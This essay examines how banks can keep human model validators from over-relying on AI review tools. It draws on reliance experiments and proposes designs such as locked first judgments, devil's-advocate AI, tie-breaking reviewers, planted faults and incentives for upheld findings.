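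Locked judgments give a bank evidence of over-reliance that an ordinary validation file lacks. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the person's first answer already matched the AI's. In the example of a hundred models, the validator and the AI agree on 80. Of the other 20, the validator objects and the AI approves on about 10, and only one or two of those are faulty. A bank that validated a hundred models a year would therefore need many years to learn how often its validators drop sound objections.

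### Time, token judgments and stubbornness

These designs can slow validators down. In the fact-checking experiment, every form of assistance made workers slower, and search results and quotations were among the slowest displays. Even the most helpful display therefore saved no time, which is a problem for a bank that buys a tool to clear a backlog. In a long validation, the tool might still save time overall. If it cut 30% from a 480-hour validation and an independent first judgment added three working days, it would save about 120 hours, more than the 67 hours it had to save in the earlier example of a bank with ten validations.

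A more serious risk is that the first judgment becomes a formality. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains why this could be rational. In a simple version of its model, a person works a problem out alone only if

(*P*<sub>H</sub> − *P*<sub>AI</sub>) × *B* > *c*

Here *P*<sub>H</sub> and *P*<sub>AI</sub> are the chances that the person and the AI are right, *B* is what being right is worth to the person, and *c* is the effort required. Even someone who is better than the AI will accept its answer if the improvement isn't worth the effort. The incentive to make that effort is weaker still for a preliminary judgment, because the validator can correct it later without penalty. A validator in a hurry could enter "approve" after ten minutes just to unlock the tool's findings.

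*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions, but the evidence on paying people is mixed. The bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, money made people more likely to override the AI and improved their accuracy. A bank could instead have a senior validator grade a sample of preliminary judgments on their own merits. A lock on the bank's own tool wouldn't stop a validator from consulting another AI first, and many conference reviewers admitted breaking similar rules.

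The opposite danger is that validators will defend the judgments they have locked in. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested a fact-checking process that took people through several steps before the AI's final advice. People became more critical and relied somewhat less on wrong advice. But they also relied less on the advice overall and felt less confident, which the researchers thought could lead to under-reliance.

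The earlier formula shows when this would matter. With a tool that catches 80% of faults, each 10-point fall in *d* adds 1.4 percentage points to the share of faults caught, while each 10-point rise in *u* subtracts 2.4. A lock that lowered *d* and raised *u* by the same amount would therefore do more harm than good. With a tool that catches only 22%, the gain is 5.5 points and the loss 0.7, so the lock would be well worth having. A bank needs to know roughly how good its tool is before it can tell whether judge-first review will help. It can also limit the harm by treating a changed judgment as normal and never counting it against the validator.

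### Evidence that the AI has chosen

Withholding the recommendation doesn't remove the AI's influence if the AI still selects the evidence. The German radiologists saw the whole scan before any alert, but a validator who works from a tool's table sees only what the tool extracted. The validator may then lock in a judgment that already reflects the tool's omissions.

The fact-checking experiment is less reassuring on this than it appears, because Jain and colleagues classified the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, even though its quotations may still have been relevant and accurate. They acknowledge this limitation. They did not test what happens when the AI leaves out the most important quotation.

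Xu and colleagues found a related failure when they had an AI break each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but did not improve the detection of deception. The AI's smaller questions covered the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but not whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. A validation tool could similarly turn a developer's file into 40 sensible checks on the sample, the variables and the code, yet include none on whether the scorecard suits the customers the bank hopes to win.

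A validator can reduce this risk by reading the developer's sampling section and the model's intended use, then listing the tests the model ought to pass, before opening the tool's table. For the invented scorecard, one line about online borrowers on that list would be enough to make the missing back-test obvious.

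## Designs that supply opposition and measure challenge

Hiding or delaying the AI's recommendation helps validators keep doubts they already have, but doesn't help a validator who has none. A bank could instead assign a person or a program to argue against approval. It would then have to test whether the arguments help, because an objection can easily be filed without being useful.

### Assigned opposition and real dissent

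The traditional method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred choice regardless of their own opinion. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, report that in past research, groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on an unopposed expert. This comparison is useful for a bank because an AI's recommendation is also expert advice that may go unopposed.

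But an assigned devil's advocate may provoke less thought than someone who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a compensation case with other group members, whose arguments the researchers had in fact written. Most of the group favoured a low payment. In some groups, one member argued for a high payment, either as a true opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

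*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters found that the devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up their initial view. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter did better than a devil's advocate, whether people didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, or even knew that the advocate agreed with it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

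A devil's advocate is probably better than no opposition, but worse than a colleague who really thinks the scorecard is unsafe. The experiments behind this comparison measured ideas and group decisions. They did not test finding faults in a technical file, where a good objection may work regardless of who raises it. They still suggest that a bank should protect validators who already disagree before it appoints a devil's advocate. Nemeth adds that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to depart from the majority, so a wrong objection can have some value.

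### AI as the opponent

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 140 online participants to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants answered, received help from an AI and answered again. For some, the AI recommended a category. For others, it acted as an analyst and set out evidence for and against each category. For the rest, it played devil's advocate and showed only evidence against the participant's answer, even when it had predicted the same answer. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 80% of the time. The researchers used one AI that was right on 90% of the items and another that was right on 65%.

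With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate led to fewer errors than a recommendation on items the AI got wrong, but more errors on items the AI got right. The devil's advocate never produced the highest overall accuracy. That came from the recommendation with the stronger AI and from the analyst with the weaker one, although the analyst's lead over the recommendation could have been due to chance. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate.

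These are early results from a small study. The stronger AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance on a good tool. Ma and colleagues also counted every final error on those two items as over-reliance, including errors participants would have made without the AI.

In a bank, the main problem with an automatic opponent would be that most approvals are correct. In the earlier example of a hundred models, a validator working alone approves 84, of which three are faulty. An AI that argued against every approval would be wrong 81 times out of 84, and the validator would probably stop reading its arguments. Something like this happened in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), where an AI played devil's advocate in group discussions. Some junior members said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But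 a senior member who had found it useful at first said that, as the sessions went on, "I kind of tended to ignore it."

An AI that disagrees only when its own analysis differs might hold people's attention longer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy over one, but five added nothing further. People over-relied on the AIs when they largely agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The AIs were separate statistical models, so their disagreements came from different predictions rather than an assigned role. But the study did not assign the disagreements at random, and the AIs may have agreed more on easy cases. A bank's AI reviewers may also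 dissent too rarely, because language models make so many of the same errors.

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes prompts that would make an AI challenge another system's explanation, for example by pointing out that predictions differ sharply between two groups. For the invented scorecard, that prompt could reveal the split between branch and online borrowers, though a routine check would too. The paper reports no test of the prompts.

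### Arguments for both answers

The AI could also argue both for and against approval. One version of this did not clearly raise accuracy in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, but two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) help show when it might be useful.

In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. An OpenAI model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave their own answer, questioned the model and then answered again. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

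Final accuracy was 73% with the paired arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did better, and they did not seem to do worse on the other questions. They also moved less towards the model's answer, roughly tripling the odds they gave it on average, while the other group raised them fivefold.

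Overall accuracy can hide a larger gain on the questions that the model got wrong. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, which made up a quarter of the total, accuracy on them rose by about 16 points. A bank that cares most about the faults its tool misses might accept that gain even if its average accuracy barely changed. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and each participant had only one such question. Participants got 72 of those 192 questions right. In 20 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. A validator can question a tool in the same way, although a newer tool may contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

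The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received the model's own list of points to check. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

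After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's reasoning.

This weakens the argument that having time to check protects validators from automation bias. A validator who reads "approve" and then spends two days on the invented file could confirm that the data are complete, the code runs and the overall back-test passes. Each check would be sound, but the validator would end up more confident without having split the loans. Unlike most of these participants, validators know their subject, so they should be better at choosing what to check. But a bank shouldn't treat hours spent on a file as proof that the validator challenged the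 model.

Ten other people researched the questions without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answer, but two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the average is very uncertain.

### Reminders, highlights and missing answers

Milder measures leave the recommendation in place and try to make people more careful with it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three of them on 400 online participants, who answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time by design. One group saw an added reminder to verify the advice, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that stopped short of the answer. When the advice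 on the logic questions differed from people's own answers, they followed it at these rates:

| What accompanied the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlights on uncertain words | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

The highlights and the missing answer reduced the use of wrong advice. They seem to have reduced the use of right advice too, though those declines could be due to chance. Only the reminder clearly made people better at telling right advice from wrong, and no design did so on the jars.

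The reminder's success is hard to trust because it rests on two questions and a borderline statistical result (p = 0.04) among many comparisons. A "Verify" label made no difference in Skitka's flight experiment, and a warning did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a notice that never changes. A bank can add such a reminder at almost no cost, but should not count it as a control.

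### A second validator who has not seen the AI's view

A second person can provide real disagreement, so nobody has to play devil's advocate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this arrangement by combining people's existing answers from ten datasets, which covered tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and fake video detection. The tie-break was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It required another person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

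People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly kept their own answer. They adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but rejected the AI's answer in only 47% when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tie-break was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

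These rates can go into the earlier example of a hundred models, 10 of them faulty, with the same assumptions about the AI and each validator:

| Arrangement | Faulty models stopped | Sound models held up | Models needing another validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator alone | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Validator sees the AI's advice and reacts as in Berger and colleagues' data | 7.5 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Another validator breaks ties | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20 |
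| Any objection, from validator or AI, stops the model | 9.4 | 17.1 | 0 |

The tie-break stops more faulty models and delays far fewer sound ones than showing the advice does. But it misses a fault whenever the tie-breaker overrules a correct objection. If a missed fault does much more harm than a delay, the bank may prefer to let any objection stand until someone tests it, and have the other validator choose the test.

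Unlike the people in Berger and colleagues' data, a real tie-breaker would know from being asked to review a model that the AI and a colleague disagree about it, and in a small team might guess which of them approved it. The bank could disguise this by also sending some agreed cases for another review. Those reviews could also catch faulty models that both the validator and the AI approved, which the tie-break never re-examines. In the example they both approve 73.5 models, of which 0.6 are faulty, so checking every one would be expensive and a random sample makes more sense.

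The tie-breaker's accuracy also matters. For the most accurate participants, the tie-break did 5.6 points better than AI advice when the tie-breaker was also highly accurate, but 2.9 points worse when the tie-breaker was among the least accurate. Banks should therefore have their best validators break ties, though these are probably also their busiest.

Rotating reviewers is a cheaper way to get a fresh view. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends rotating the review of AI output among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes that reviewers missed, and occasionally bringing in outside experts, who lack the familiarity that leads to complacency. The article reports no trial of these measures. Rotation could plausibly stop a validator from growing used to one tool's style, but a newcomer also knows less about the model and so may lean on the tool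 more. Nemeth's findings give some reason to doubt the weekly skeptic, because the role is assigned, though looking for errors requires less sincerity than arguing a case.

### Why override rates mislead

A bank that adopts any of these arrangements will want to know whether validators are challenging more. It can't tell this from the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that validators reverse, although that is the easiest figure to collect.

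In the example, the AI approves two faulty models and objects to nine sound ones, so it is wrong about 11 of the hundred. A perfect validator would override those 11 recommendations. A validator who overrode 11 at random would correct about one mistake and create about ten new ones, but both would report an override rate of 11%. If the AI improved until it was wrong about only two models, the perfect validator's rate would fall to 2%, which a committee might mistake for complacency. A target for overrides would make the rate even less informative, because validators could meet it by reversing correct recommendations.

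More elaborate measures can fail in the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The rate rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% when the AI also broke its advice down and explained it. It rose because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was right 75% of the time, not because they got better at spotting wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would score 75% on this measure, higher than any group in the experiment.

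A bank needs to measure separately how validators respond when the tool's recommendation is right and when it is wrong. For ordinary models, the bank may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was right.

### Planting faults

When a bank seeds faults itself, it doesn't have to wait to find out whether a reviewer was right, because it already knows where the faults are. Airport security uses this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and the screener soon learns whether an alarm was a test. Coney similarly recommends that banks occasionally put errors into AI output, count how many the reviewers catch, and share the results anonymously with the team.

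Planting faults might also help people stay alert. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people tune out if they check a system every day and never find anything wrong. A validator who knows some files contain planted faults has a reason to keep looking, though the effect could wear off.

The bank can plant a fault in the developer's file, for instance by removing the results for online borrowers, which tests the validator and the tool together. Or it can alter the tool's draft, by deleting a correct finding or lowering its severity, to test how far the validator relies on the tool. The second method is more efficient for studying deference because, if the tool catches 80% of faults, few of the altered developer files would pair a real fault with a mistaken "approve".

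A perfect score on a few faults proves less than it seems to. Suppose validators miss a share *m* of all faults. Their chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that would produce such a score 5% of the time:

*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes this limit for judging AI agents, and it works equally well for people:

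| Faults planted, none missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Airport screeners see enough bags for test results to accumulate quickly, but a validator might finish only ten or twenty files a year, so a bank can measure a team's miss rate this way long before it can measure one person's. If the team misses two of 20 faults, its observed miss rate is 10%, but the upper confidence limit is 28%. The faults also have to be independent. Ahmadi Achachlouei treats variants of one case as a cluster, so five files that all lack a back-test by sales channel provide much less information than five files with different faults.

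To test whether the AI's recommendation weakens challenge, a bank needs to compare validators who see it with validators who don't. If a mistaken "approve" cut the share of faults detected from 70% to 50%, the bank would need about 90 reviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Few banks could run that many reviews alone, but several could pool their results or plant more than one fault in each file.

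The files should also include harmless oddities, because otherwise a validator who objects to everything gets a perfect score. A bank could count its validators' false alarms on them, as Ahmadi Achachlouei does for AI agents. It could also copy the scoring method planned for the pilot with real agents, in which a third person settles disagreements between the two scorers.

Planted faults are easy to give away. In one review of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test files, three reworded hints at the answers, including a change log that mentioned a superseded table, passed all 64 automatic checks. Someone who did not plant the fault should read the file before a validator sees it. Real failures, such as the division error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, are a good source of faults to plant. The bank also has to keep changing the faults, or validators will learn to look for the old ones.

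### Keeping planted faults out of live approvals

If a fault planted to test validators goes unnoticed, the bank could approve a model on the basis of a false file. Using retired models is the safest option, but validators would probably recognise the exercise and take more care than usual, as Bo and colleagues suspect their own participants may have done. The results would then overstate how well the team usually finds faults.

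Testing during live work is more realistic but needs stricter controls. The bank could plant faults only in a copy of the file, leaving the model's code and data untouched. Internal audit, which does not take part in the validation, could keep a sealed list of the copies. The approval system would block a final verdict on any model on that list until audit had revealed the fault, restored the original file and had the validator confirm the affected conclusions. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes tying each approval to an exact version of the evidence, identified by a digital fingerprint. A signature on an altered copy could then not approve the real model. The demonstration software creates the fingerprints, but the approval check is still a proposal.

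Software can also interfere with the test. In an earlier version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test, a program silently repaired an altered file before checking it. If a bank's system did that, it would remove the planted fault and then record that the validator had missed it. The bank should confirm that the fault is still in the file when the validator opens it.

Validators should know that the bank plants faults, but not when. Secret tests could make validators distrust the bank, and a validator who suspects a test may mistake a real fault for a planted one. The bank can reduce that risk by requiring validators to report every fault in the normal way and by promptly revealing which ones were planted, before developers spend time trying to fix them.

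### Rewarding findings without inviting trivial ones

Measuring challenge will change little if the bank still rewards speed. Hall describes the commercial pressure to advertise that an AI agent took three minutes and to leave out the hours people spent checking its work. A validator who raises an objection adds to those hours, so the bank has to reward the validator when the objection proves right.

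Paying for every finding would encourage validators to split one weakness into five or object to the formatting of a table. Suppose instead that a validator gains *R* when an independent reviewer upholds a finding and loses *c* when the reviewer rejects it. By the earlier calculation, the validator can expect to gain from objecting to a model the AI has approved only if *R* is more than about 5.8 times *c*. The bank should set the ratio according to how much worse it considers a missed fault than a false objection. It should also scale *R* to the severity of the weakness and count findings with the same root cause as one.

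The rewards and penalties could be part of the annual appraisal, as US supervisors suggested in 2011. They need not be money, which has had mixed effects on reliance in experiments. Requesting a quick extra test should not count against the validator. Validators also need credit for correctly approving a sound model. Otherwise, those who review the best developers' work would earn the least credit and have a reason to invent faults.
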